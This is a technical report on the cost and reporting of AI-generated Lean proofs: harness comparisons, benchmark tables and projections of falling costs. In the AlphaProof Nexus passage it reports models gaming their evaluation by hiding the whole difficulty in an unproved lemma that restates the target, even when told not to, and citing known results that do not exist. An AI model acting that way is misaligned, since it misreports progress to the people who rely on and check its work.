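| Number of papers that mention it | 40 | 1,000 | B |
| Logarithm (base 10) of that number | 6.0 | 3.0 | A |
| 1 if it is among the 300 most mentioned, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | B |

Using the logarithm is reasonable if one thinks the thousandth paper on a problem adds less evidence of its importance than the tenth. Binder's counts follow the last rule, which includes only the top 300 problems and weights them equally in the total. His separate bands partly make up for this.

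Mathematicians disagree about which open problems are important, so no formula will settle how to weight them. In a commentary for Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Bloom, who helped select the problems for FrontierMath: Open Problems, writes that he expects every mathematician to wonder why some of them are there. If a team names the problems its system solved, readers can at least apply their own weights.

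### Why the failures have to be public too

The example leaves out how many problems each system attempted. If A attempted 1,000 problems to get its ten solutions and B attempted two to get its one, their success rates were 1% and 50%. If B had instead attempted 500 major problems, its success rate would be 0.2%, but the published solutions would look the same.

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not", which Adamczewski and Bloom say leaves "a numerator without a denominator". Tao also objected that companies often don't report the cost, the amount of human guidance or how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models rarely attempt the same problems.

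Teams should publish the names of the problems they attempt as well as the number. OpenAI's total of about 4,000 problems gives a solve rate of 9% for its October release, but readers need the names of the 3,600 or so it didn't solve to judge whether the system failed on famous conjectures or obscure ones. Other teams could also run their own systems on the same problems, and mathematicians could check whether any were already solved. Teams should make the list before the runs begin, because a team that makes it afterwards can leave out embarrassing failures.

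A dated list of problems will matter more as good ones become scarcer. Tao compares good problems to a non-renewable resource that AI is now mining. If systems solve the easier problems first, their success rate on the rest will fall even as they improve, and only a record of earlier attempts on the same problems can show the improvement.

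## Why can one system prove the same theorem more cheaply than another?

The cost of a proof depends on the harness as well as the model. Moalla and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on the same 100 PutnamBench problems in two harnesses, with a cap of $20 per problem. It solved 18 problems in AxProverBase, at an average cost of $17.39 per problem attempted, and 69 in h1, at an average of $9.00. The model and its prices were the same, so the gap came from how each harness used tokens.

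### Ways to spend more on a problem

Letting a model reason for longer before each action uses more output tokens, the most expensive kind, but it can still lower the total cost. When Moalla and colleagues raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning setting from low to high in h1, it solved 99 of the 100 problems instead of 89. The average cost fell from $20.63 to $5.34 because the model needed far fewer rounds with Lean.

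Another way is repair, in which the model reads Lean's error messages and corrects its proof. With repetition, the model starts again from scratch, so it loses any progress from the failed attempt but also gets away from a bad approach.

Decomposition splits a theorem into lemmas that the system can prove separately. Suppose a proof needs five lemmas, and each try at a lemma has a 50% chance of success. A system that writes all five at once, and starts again if any of them fails, needs 2⁵ = 32 tries on average, or 160 lemma proofs. A system that keeps each lemma proof Lean accepts needs an average of two tries per lemma, or ten lemma proofs in total. The system loses this advantage if a lemma is false, or if the lemmas together don't imply the theorem.

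A system can also run many agents in parallel, which mainly saves time, as in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes.

Most systems combine several of these methods. They differ mainly in whether the harness prescribes a method or leaves the choice to the model.

### The h1 loop

h1 leaves almost everything to the model. It repeats five steps:

1. **Edit.** The model receives a Lean file with `sorry` where the proof should be. It changes a passage at a time instead of rewriting the file, and it may add lemmas of its own.
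2. **Compile.** Lean checks the file after every edit, and the harness returns the errors and a list of what remains to be proved. The model can also search Mathlib or test a fragment of code separately.
3. **Submit.** The model submits the file when it considers the proof complete. The harness forces a submission after a set number of turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and tool use. A separate program, SafeVerify, then checks that the file proves the original statement without gaps or new axioms.
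4. **Reflect.** If SafeVerify rejects the file, a further model call condenses the record of the work into a summary. It lists what Lean has confirmed, which approaches failed and which Mathlib theorems looked useful.
5. **Continue.** The model starts a new conversation with the summary and the current file, so it keeps every lemma it has proved.

Because the file survives from one round to the next, h1 gets much of the saving from decomposition without a separate planning stage.

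Prompts also affect the cost of a proof. h1's prompts tell the model not to give up because a problem is open, and the summarizer not to repeat claims that a problem is impossible. On six open Erdős problems, one attempt with these prompts succeeded more often than six attempts with one-line prompts, with every attempt capped at $150. The longer prompts also explain the tools and the rules for disproofs, so encouragement may not be the main reason for the difference.

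### Goedel-Architect and AlphaProof Nexus

Goedel-Architect plans the whole proof first. As Chung and colleagues describe it, a model writes a "blueprint", a graph of definitions and lemmas in Lean that leads to the theorem. Each lemma lists the others that its proof may use. Separate provers then work on all the lemmas in parallel, and each receives only its own lemma and the ones it lists.

When a prover fails on a lemma, it must report why. It may give a Lean proof that the lemma is false, or it may report that the lemma is too hard and propose smaller ones. Another model call uses these reports to revise the graph, keeping the lemmas that already have proofs. On PutnamBench, the system solved 200 problems with the first graph and a total of 508 with up to 16 revisions.

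Provers disproved at least one lemma on 292 of the 672 problems. One lemma in the blueprint for a 1971 problem stated that any non-decreasing, whole-number function with f(mn) = f(m)f(n) must be a power function, f(n) = nᵏ. The function that always equals 0 is a counterexample, so the next version of the lemma required f(1) = 1.

The full AlphaProof Nexus system follows its plan less strictly but has more components. A model ranks the partial proofs in a shared pool by comparing seven at a time, which produces ratings like those of chess players. To choose which proof to continue, the system combines these ratings with a preference for proofs that few agents have tried. It also stores AlphaProof's result on each small gap so that it doesn't have to run AlphaProof on the same gap again. The basic version has none of these components, and its agents work independently in a loop similar to h1's.

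A partial proof can be rated higher than it deserves. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined highly rated partial proofs from failed searches, they often found the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the target. The model did this even when instructed not to. Other partial proofs relied on supposedly known results that do not exist.

### The same problems in different harnesses

The table shows the main comparisons Moalla and colleagues report between h1 and other systems. MerLean recursively breaks theorems into lemmas. Humanfia, like h1, is a simple loop.

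| Problems | h1 | Other system | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 598 solved, $1.08 per problem | Goedel-Architect: 597, $1.47 | Nearly |
| PutnamBench | 642 solved, $6.32 per problem | Goedel-Architect, July version: 642, $5.80 | Partly; Goedel-Architect also used a cheaper model |
| PutnamBench | 670 solved, $9.17 per problem | Humanfia: 670, $44.60 | Yes, GPT-5.5 |
| Putnam 2025 | 12 of 12, $565 in total | Numina-Lean-Agent: 12 of 12, budget of $1,800 | No; Numina-Lean-Agent used three models |
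| FormalQualBench | 9 of 23, $43.92 per solved problem, failures excluded | MerLean: 10 of 23, $118.35 on the same basis | Yes, Claude Opus 4.7 |

The first comparison is the closest test of whether a planned graph of lemmas saves money, because both systems used DeepSeek V4 Flash to write the Lean proofs. However, h1 made one attempt per problem, while Goedel-Architect made up to four and had prose proofs to guide it. Some of those prose proofs may have come from the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the models do not match exactly.

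The 27% difference in price is also uncertain. The $1.08 depends on an estimate of how much input came from the cache, and Goedel-Architect's developers did not specify the prices behind their figure. At 508 solved problems, h1 becomes the more expensive system, at $0.46 per problem compared with $0.44 for Goedel-Architect. The two systems therefore cost about the same, which is still notable because h1 reached the same score without a blueprint.

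For problem A5 of Putnam 2025, Numina-Lean-Agent's developers built a special workflow in which a coordinating agent assigned parts of the proof to other agents. They also supplied a hint from GPT-5.2. In h1, GPT-5.2 solved A5 by itself for $81.52, against the $1,000 cap mentioned earlier, so that model did not need the special workflow. The workflow may have saved time, since Numina-Lean-Agent took 65 hours of running time over the twelve problems and h1 took 161.

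MerLean's extra problem on FormalQualBench was a theorem about groups by Burnside. MerLean split it into a graph of 32 parts and proved it in just over three hours. With the same model, h1 failed in eleven attempts that cost $6,000 in total. h1 succeeded only with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### One long attempt or several short ones

A budget of $300 can pay for one long attempt or three attempts of $100 each. The choice would make no difference if every dollar had the same chance of producing a proof, however long the attempt had run. One long attempt is better when proved lemmas and lessons from errors make success more likely as the work goes on, while starting again is better when attempts tend either to succeed early or to get stuck.

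Moalla and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which repetition wins. An attempt has an 80% chance of succeeding after $1, a 10% chance of succeeding after $100, and a 10% chance of failing after $100. With failures included, single attempts cost about $23 per success:

```
(0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $100) / 0.9 = $23.11
```

Now suppose that two attempts run at once and both stop at the first proof. There is a 96% chance that at least one succeeds quickly, for a total of $2. Otherwise the pair costs $200. At least one attempt succeeds 99% of the time, so the cost per success is about $10:

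```
(0.96 × $2 + 0.04 × $200) / 0.99 = $10.02
```

On open problems, long attempts did better at moderate budgets. The researchers ran h1 16 times on each of six Erdős problems, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model as AlphaProof Nexus. The table covers five of the six problems and gives costs averaged over successes, as AlphaProof Nexus's published figures do.

| System | Success rate | Average cost of a success |
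|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, basic version, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, full system | 76% | $317, plus the cost of AlphaProof |

Long attempts kept their advantage when failures were included. Single h1 attempts averaged $138, while groups of three shorter attempts needed $202 to reach at least the same success rate. At higher budgets, though, more attempts helped. On problem 152, running ten attempts at once with a low cap on each gave an 87.5% success rate for $483, better than any smaller number of attempts at that price.

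The choice of five problems favors h1, because it includes only problems that all three systems had solved at least once. The sixth, problem 125, is about how thinly spread the sums of two kinds of numbers can be, those with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and those with only the same digits in base 4. All 16 of h1's attempts ended when Lean took too long to respond. The full AlphaProof Nexus system solved the problem in half of its attempts, while the basic version succeeded in only one of ten groups of ten attempts. With problem 125 included, h1's success rate falls to 69%, slightly below the full system's 72%.

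The timeouts may reflect a weakness in h1's connection to Lean rather than its method, but a user would still have had to pay for those attempts. With only six problems, one such failure is enough to change which system leads.

### Why caching, small edits and search change the cost

h1 costs less to run than AxProverBase because it changes a few lines after each round of feedback, while AxProverBase writes a complete new proof. On the 51 problems that only h1 solved, the two harnesses made a similar number of main model calls, averaging 275 for h1 and 287 for AxProverBase. The table prices their average token use at Gemini 3 Flash's rates of $0.50 per million tokens for new input, $0.05 for cached input and $3 for output.

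| | AxProverBase | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 5.97 million tokens, $17.91 | 0.63 million tokens, $1.88 |
| New input | 4.24 million tokens, $2.12 | 4.90 million tokens, $2.45 |
| Cached input | Almost none | 18.2 million tokens, $0.91 |
| Total | $20.03 | $5.25 |

h1 used more than twice as many tokens but cost about a quarter as much. Small edits reduced its output by nearly 90%. Caching then made it cheap to reread the conversation. Without the cache, the same work would have cost $13.45.

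Small edits also prevent errors. In AxProverBase, 42% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed compilations stopped at an import of a library file that Lean couldn't load. This can't happen in h1 because its file already loads all of Mathlib. On one 1972 problem, AxProverBase spent its $20 on 287 compilations, of which 175 failed in this way and 84 had syntax errors. h1 solved the problem with 20 edits for $0.15.

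Caching seems to favor very long conversations, but they have a drawback. Moalla and colleagues varied how many turns the model could take before the harness summarized the model's work and started a new conversation. They used Gemini 3 Flash on the 100 PutnamBench problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 100 FATE-X algebra problems.

| Turns before a summary | PutnamBench sample | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|
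| 1 | 50 | 39 |
| 10 | 72 | 65 |
| 200 | 60 | 52 |

When the harness summarized after every turn, it could reuse almost nothing from the cache, and each solved problem cost about twice as much as when it summarized every ten turns. With 200 turns between summaries, 86% of the input came from the cache, but the model solved fewer problems, probably because models use information less well as a conversation grows. With DeepSeek V4 Flash on all of PutnamBench, h1 solved 554 problems at $1.96 each without summaries and reached the same number at $0.69 each with them. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* reports a similar effect in AxProverBase, where an agent that managed its own notes proved 7% more theorems at a 20% lower total cost.

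Search tools let the model look up the exact name of a theorem instead of guessing. With only the file editor, h1 solved 49 problems in each set. With all its tools, it solved 69 and 63. Adding just one search tool, or just the tool for testing code fragments, recovered most of the difference. Removing any one tool from the full toolkit reduced the number solved by at most four, which could be chance in single runs on 100 problems.

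Finally, the harness has to keep the model revising its proof after failures. In Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 FATE-X problems. It solved 73 when Claude Code was given h1's prompt and Lean tools, and 83 in h1 itself. On one problem, Claude Code submitted the same rejected file 170 times. In h1, the model changed the file after each of 17 failures and then solved the problem. Technical errors also ended some of the Claude Code runs, so the difference between 73 and 83 is not due to persistence alone.

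### LEVER's cost-aware search

LEVER, as Jain and colleagues describe it, uses predicted costs to decide what to work on next. It keeps a graph in which each goal can have several alternative plans, and each plan consists of smaller goals. A plan needs all its goals, but a goal needs only one successful plan, so

```
cost to finish a plan = sum of the costs to finish its goals
cost to finish a goal = lowest cost among its plans
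```

For each new goal, LEVER uses a language model to estimate the cost of proving it, choosing from seven price levels between about 2 and 50 cents. LEVER works on the plan with the lowest estimated remaining cost and updates its estimates as it records actual costs. If the current plan seems much more expensive than a fresh one would be, LEVER prompts the model for a new plan. Making the estimates accounts for less than 1% of LEVER's spending.

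In the PutnamBench test described earlier, LEVER solved 77 problems, compared with 64 for the single-conversation agent, and cost 34% less. Most of the saving probably comes from shorter conversations. LEVER works on each goal in a separate conversation, so it read 17.9 million input tokens per problem instead of 42 million, although it wrote more text than the other agent. Its cost estimates probably contributed less to the saving, because it rarely abandoned a plan based on predicted cost.

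The 34% saving is also based on the assumption that both systems got 90% of their input from the cache. The actual shares were 86% for LEVER and 94% for the other system, which made LEVER only 16% cheaper. Jain and colleagues did not test LEVER against h1, which also limits conversation length.

### Specialised workflows or simple loops

The strongest argument for specialised workflows is that they have solved problems, such as Erdős problem 125 and Burnside's theorem, that simple loops with the same model did not. They can also finish sooner by working on several lemmas at once. Some projects are too large for one conversation or file, and h1 handles only a single file. Moalla and colleagues accept that such projects need many agents that share results, but they would let the agents decide how to cooperate.

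A workflow can also save money without solving more problems. *VERITAS* (2026) tests a prover built from several specialised agents, using two models and removing one part at a time. Removing the agent that plans strategy or the one that retrieves theorems changed the number of solved problems by at most two. Another agent, the Critic, lowered the cost of the search by 29% with one model and 21% with the other.

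Some of the evidence for workflows comes from comparisons with weak alternatives. Chung and colleagues tested a simple agent that used DeepSeek V4 Flash and could call Lean. It solved 54.5% of 200 sampled PutnamBench problems in up to 32 attempts each, well below Goedel-Architect's 76%. But h1 used the same model and solved 89% of the full benchmark in one attempt per problem. The simple agent's low score was therefore due to its design rather than a limit on simple agents in general.

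Simple loops are also easier to build, and they improve when the model does. Moalla and colleagues see this as an example of the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computing eventually beat those built on human expertise. Replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with its successor raised h1's score on FormalQualBench from 9 to 13, above MerLean's 10, although MerLean might also have improved with the newer model.

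Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose their full system for the search over 353 Erdős problems because simple loops had done poorly on competition problems when they planned the work. They later found that the basic version could solve all nine problems the full system had solved. The basic version still needed a strong model, and it solved none with two smaller Gemini models.

The evidence for h1 is stronger on competition problems than on open ones, where the direct comparison covers only six problems. Most of the benchmark results come from single runs, and h1's designers ran the benchmarks themselves. They compared h1 only with results published by 27 August 2026, so their claim to the best scores does not cover systems released since.

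## How fast is the cost of proofs falling, and how far could it fall?

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given AI capability falls "very roughly" five- to tenfold a year. The evidence comes mainly from benchmarks with short answers, and nobody has measured a yearly rate for research mathematics. The cost of Lean proofs also seems to be falling quickly, but there are too few comparisons to give a reliable rate.

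### What counts as a fall in cost

A valid trend tracks the price of a fixed result on a fixed set of problems, such as solving 640 of PutnamBench's 672 problems. The price at each date should be that of the cheapest system that can achieve the result. The accounting also has to be consistent, so that the cost of failed attempts isn't included in one year and left out the next. Ideally, no model has seen the solutions in training.

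Most published figures don't meet these conditions. OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 cost about $200 each. A month later, its Navier–Stokes proof cost millions of dollars. These are different problems, so the figures don't show that proofs became more expensive.

PutnamBench comes closest to showing a trend. According to figures collected by Moalla and colleagues, Aleph had solved 637 problems by late December 2025, at an average of $54 per solved problem. In July 2026, Goedel-Architect solved 642 at $5.80 per problem. The cost thus fell ninefold in just over six months, and the true fall was larger because Aleph's figure leaves out failures. However, Aleph may not have been the cheapest way to reach that score in December, and newer models may have seen more Putnam solutions in training.

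### Where the savings come from

The cost of a result is the number of tokens used multiplied by their average price. Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins reduce the price of a token. A more efficient model can lower the price by needing less computing per token, or use fewer tokens by reasoning more directly. A better harness mostly saves tokens or makes more use of the cache. For example, moving GPT-5.5 from Humanfia to h1 cut the cost of PutnamBench by a factor of almost five.

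These savings multiply, but they can also offset each other. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but each one cost around three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year.

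### Estimates of the yearly fall

Earlier estimates often tracked the price per token. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for the same level of performance fell by more than a factor of ten between April 2023 and March 2025. Epoch AI now considers that analysis imperfect evidence, partly because it doesn't account for reasoning models, which generate far more tokens per answer.

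Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by calculating what it cost to run each model on a whole benchmark. They used prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and fitted an equation of this form:

```
log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × (transformed score) + c × time
```

The number c measures how fast the cost changes at a fixed score. The fit includes only models on the cost-performance frontier, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on a mock version of an American high-school mathematics competition, the cost fell five- to tenfold a year. With all models included, the fall was little more than half as large.

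Gundlach and colleagues then tried to separate the causes by measuring the fall for open-weight models alone, meaning models whose parameters are public. Anyone can run these models, so competition should keep profit margins on them thin. Dividing this fall by the fall in hardware prices left about a threefold fall a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Dividing the full five- to tenfold fall by three leaves a factor of 1.7 to 3.3 for hardware and competition together. Science questions and short competition problems need little or no harness, so savings from better harnesses would probably add to this fall.

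The rate also depended on the level of performance. The cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The cost of a new capability may therefore fall quickly at first and more slowly later.

Training also appears to be getting more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that a developer needs about a sixth as much computing each year to train an equally capable model. According to Epoch AI, the method compares the growth in models' capabilities with the growth in training computing, and attributes to better software the improvement that added computing doesn't explain.

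Savings in training computing lead to smaller savings in inference. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a model's size, and therefore its computing per token, grows with the square root of its training computing. By that rule, a sixfold reduction in training computing reduces the computing per token by a factor of about 2.4 (√6 ≈ 2.4). This is slightly below their own threefold estimate, which also includes savings from using fewer tokens.

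Ho and colleagues' figure may be too low. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the computing used to train models have typically been too high. If those overestimates have grown over time, researchers have been crediting extra computing with gains that came from software. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

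Kaplan's data also show that a model can improve without getting better at predicting text, its original training task. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) predicted text almost equally well, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. If a developer can improve a model this way without making it larger, the price per token does not have to rise.

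### Does rising token use cancel the gain?

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason for longer, which raises the cost of every use. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether this makes the best agents less competitive with people. He used data from METR, an organisation that measures AI agents' time horizons on software tasks. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half of the time. Ord divided the cost of each task by its length to get an hourly cost.

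At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. They cost much more on the longest tasks they could manage, with Grok 4 rising to $13 an hour and o3 to $350. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that costs at the frontier are rising faster than the length of the tasks. He notes that he had few models to compare, that the prices for OpenAI's models may have been too high, and that he had not plotted the costs against release dates.

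Epoch AI's reply mainly concerns a related essay, in which Ord compared two charts of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning. Ord inferred that developers would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. On this view, users will have to keep paying for long reasoning because it would be expensive for developers to train models that don't need it.

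Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that users must pay for those steps each time. But it considers the 10,000-fold figure unreliable, because the charts have few points and no numbers on the computing axis, and newer training methods are probably more efficient. It also points out that Ord's cost comparison covers only models that were the best available at release, so it misses how cheaply later models can do the same task.

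The two sides mostly measure different things. Ord tracks the cost of the hardest tasks each new model can do, while Epoch AI tracks how the cost of a fixed level of performance changes over time. As the FrontierMath example shows, a fixed task still gets cheaper despite rising token use, but that rise can make the newest results expensive. Ord allows for this when he writes that people would have to wait for new capabilities to become affordable.

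Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. In the same data, the cost of running a benchmark on new models stayed level or rose because those models were larger and reasoned for longer.

Moalla and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, which has the same token prices, in h1. On the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, the average cost fell from $25.97 to $7.87, and the number solved rose from eleven to twelve. On FormalQualBench's graduate-level theorems, the average cost of a success rose from $43.92 to $49.46. But the newer model solved four more theorems, which were probably harder, so the higher average doesn't show that proofs of the same theorems became more expensive.

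### Two models in the same harness

h1 provides the best evidence of what a newer model can save on mathematics, because Moalla and colleagues kept the harness the same. The table compares Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Conjectures, solved sample | 66 of 100 with a cap of $25 per problem | 66 of 100 with a cap below $9 |
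| FATE-X | 81 of 100 at $113 per problem | 90 of 100 at $38 per problem |
| IMO 2026 | 6 of 6 at $54.37 per problem | 6 of 6 at about $8 per problem |

The savings range from nearly threefold to more than sixfold. On FATE-X the threefold saving is an underestimate, since Sol also solved nine more problems. The IMO comparison is the closest to a valid trend because both models solved every problem and the solutions could not have been in either model's training data, but it covers only six problems.

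Most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens, because Sol's list prices are 2.5 times as high as Gemini's. Caching offset the higher price for input. On FATE-X, 96% of Sol's input came from the cache, compared with 70% of Gemini's, so a million input tokens cost an average of about $0.67 for Sol and $0.74 for Gemini. (This ignores Gemini's higher rate for very long inputs.) Sol's output still cost 2.5 times as much per token.

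These figures do not give a yearly rate, because they compare products from two companies, mostly in single runs, and the models were released close together. Extrapolating a sixfold saving over a few months to a full year would produce a very large number that one unusual run could change.

A newer model doesn't always save money. Humanfia's reported cost on PutnamBench was $44.60 per problem with GPT-5.5 and $44.50 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which has the same token prices. The harness may have prevented Sol from working more efficiently, or the two figures may include some of the same runs.

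### From $3 million to $100,000

Suppose that a result costs $3 million when a machine first produces it, and that the cost then falls by a factor of r every year. The time it takes to reach a lower cost is

```
years = log(starting cost / target cost) / log(r)
```

Going from $3 million to $100,000 is a 30-fold fall. If the cost falls tenfold a year, that takes log 30 / log 10 ≈ 1.5 years, and if it falls fivefold a year, about 2.1 years. The table also includes Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of threefold a year from algorithms alone, which would apply if hardware prices and profit margins stopped falling.

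| Target cost | Tenfold a year | Fivefold a year | Threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1.5 years | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |
| $10,000 | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 5.2 years |
| $1,000 | 3.5 years | 5.0 years | 7.3 years |

The starting cost has only a modest effect on these dates. If the first proof cost $6 million instead of $3 million, each date would be about four months later at the tenfold rate and five months later at the fivefold rate. The first proof may also cost more than necessary, as may have been the case for Navier–Stokes.

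The yearly rate matters far more, and it is the weakest part of the projection because it comes from questions that a model answers in a single response, whereas a $3 million proof may take thousands of agents working for days. Even for ordinary software tasks, Gundlach and colleagues had data on too few models to be sure that the cost had fallen at all. Reaching $100,000 would take 6.4 years at their slowest rate, 1.7-fold a year, and one year at their fastest, 31-fold.

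The projection also assumes that the cost of "the same result" remains a meaningful measure after the first proof. Once a proof is public, later models can learn from it and reproduce it at very little cost. The cost of solving a comparable unsolved problem would be more useful, but nobody can reliably tell in advance which problems are comparable. Researchers could test the projection by keeping a set of solved problems secret, as First Proof does before each round, and running new models on the same set every year. They would have to prevent the models' developers from keeping the questions.

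Smaller models may also stop catching up with larger ones. Much of the fall in cost comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one. Epoch AI expects that models below some size cannot have strong general abilities as agents, however well developers distil them. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. If research proofs need a large model, their cost could fall more slowly than benchmarks suggest.

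Finally, the formula assumes that every part of the cost falls. Suppose $50,000 of the $3 million pays experts to check the proof, and their time gets no cheaper. The cost of computing then has to fall from $2.95 million to $50,000 for the total to reach $100,000, which takes 1.8 years if it falls tenfold a year, or 2.5 years if it falls fivefold. The total cannot fall below $50,000 unless checking also gets cheaper.

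### What could slow the fall or speed it up

Developers can charge a premium for a model that has no close rival. OpenAI's price for a million output tokens rose from $14 for GPT-5.2 to $30 for GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra costs $50. If only the best model can solve a problem, solving it will cost the premium price until a competitor catches up. Gundlach and colleagues found that in the middle band of GPQA-Diamond scores, the price of closed models dropped suddenly while the price of open ones did not, which may have been an effect of competition.

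For some proofs, competitors are already close. In h1, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash proved 64 of the 100 solved Formal Conjectures problems at an average cost of $4.89. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 73 with a cap of $150 per problem.

Scarce chips could keep prices up even while models improve. If demand for computing grows faster than supply, the rent for a chip rises, and a proof that needs half as many chip-hours may cost as much as before. The price of an individual model can also rise when the cheapest companies offering it stop doing so. Gundlach and colleagues found such cases among old models and left these increases out of their analysis.

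The remaining open problems may also be harder than the ones machines have solved. This doesn't slow the fall in cost for any particular problem, but it could keep the average cost of new results level or even raise it. A university department with a fixed budget would then be unable to afford this year's results, even though the kind proved last year had become cheap.

AI could make costs fall faster by helping to design its successors. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses a METR report on this effect at Anthropic. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed it. If costs also began to fall twice as fast, a tenfold fall would take six months, and the cost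 of the $3 million result would drop to $100,000 in about nine months.

Faster research may not lower costs at the same pace, though. METR estimates that the rate at which OpenAI's models improve at predicting text has been four to ten times higher since early 2026 than before. Radar Digital reports that improvement on measures of what the models can do has sped up by much less.

### How low the cost could go

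Almost all the money spent on a machine proof goes to finding it rather than writing it down. At GPT-5.6 Sol's output price, writing out a 6,000-word proof costs about $0.24. The longest Lean proof that h1 produced had 7,124 lines. At 20 tokens per line, writing it out would cost about $4 at the same price. A system that made fewer mistakes could therefore greatly reduce the cost of most proofs before the cost of writing them out became a limit.

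The minimum cost is much higher for very long proofs. Writing out the Riemann hypothesis proof once would cost about $17,000 at Astra's price, so better search alone could not bring its cost down to $1,000. That would require tokens at least 17 times cheaper or a much shorter proof.

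## What does it cost to formalise and check mathematics by computer?

A computer-checked theorem requires three separate pieces of work: finding a proof, writing it in a language such as Lean, and confirming that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the argument, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean. Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, but nobody had a complete formal version until August 2026.

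Systems such as h1 search for proofs directly in Lean, so their published costs cover both finding a proof and formalising it. Those costs exclude checking that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, which a person still has to do.

### Why checking is cheap

Lean's kernel checks each step of a proof against fixed rules and does not search for steps, so its running time depends on the size of the proof, not on how hard the proof was to find.

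*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records how long it took to check that proof's 17 million lines. The checker nanoda needed just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and a newer one, con-leche, needed 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. If a thread rents for 5 cents an hour, those runs cost about $1.85 and $0.17 respectively.

Checking a proof takes longer if its source code must be compiled first. When Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores, but even on that machine the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, he reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog.

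Checking a proof in prose takes far more human time. A reviewer found a serious gap in Wiles's first version two months into the checking, and Wiles needed another year to repair it. AI has made it quicker to find mistakes in prose proofs. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page human-written draft that also claimed to prove the hypothesis. A specialist had been reading the draft for months when it went online, and about eight hours later readers using AI models had reported problems. But a model finding no mistake in a prose proof is much weaker evidence that the proof is correct than a kernel accepting a formal one.

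The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement is the intended one, or whether an accompanying paper is right. According to Torres's summary of their work, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem can therefore be true even if the written proof is wrong.

### Library size, Wiedijk's list and the de Bruijn factor

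The simplest measure of progress in formal mathematics is how much has been formalised. Anthropic's Fermat proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib. Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, has formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes the result as the largest integrated, reusable library of its kind. Together, the four projects in the table below have about 89 million lines, at least 34 times as many as Mathlib.

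The number of lines of code is a poor measure of a formalisation's value, because an AI system can produce millions of lines that nobody wants to use. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, by seven experts in formalisation (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), gives an example. In February, the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. The people already working on that project found the company's code so hard to clean up that they threw it away and wrote their own, with help from AI.

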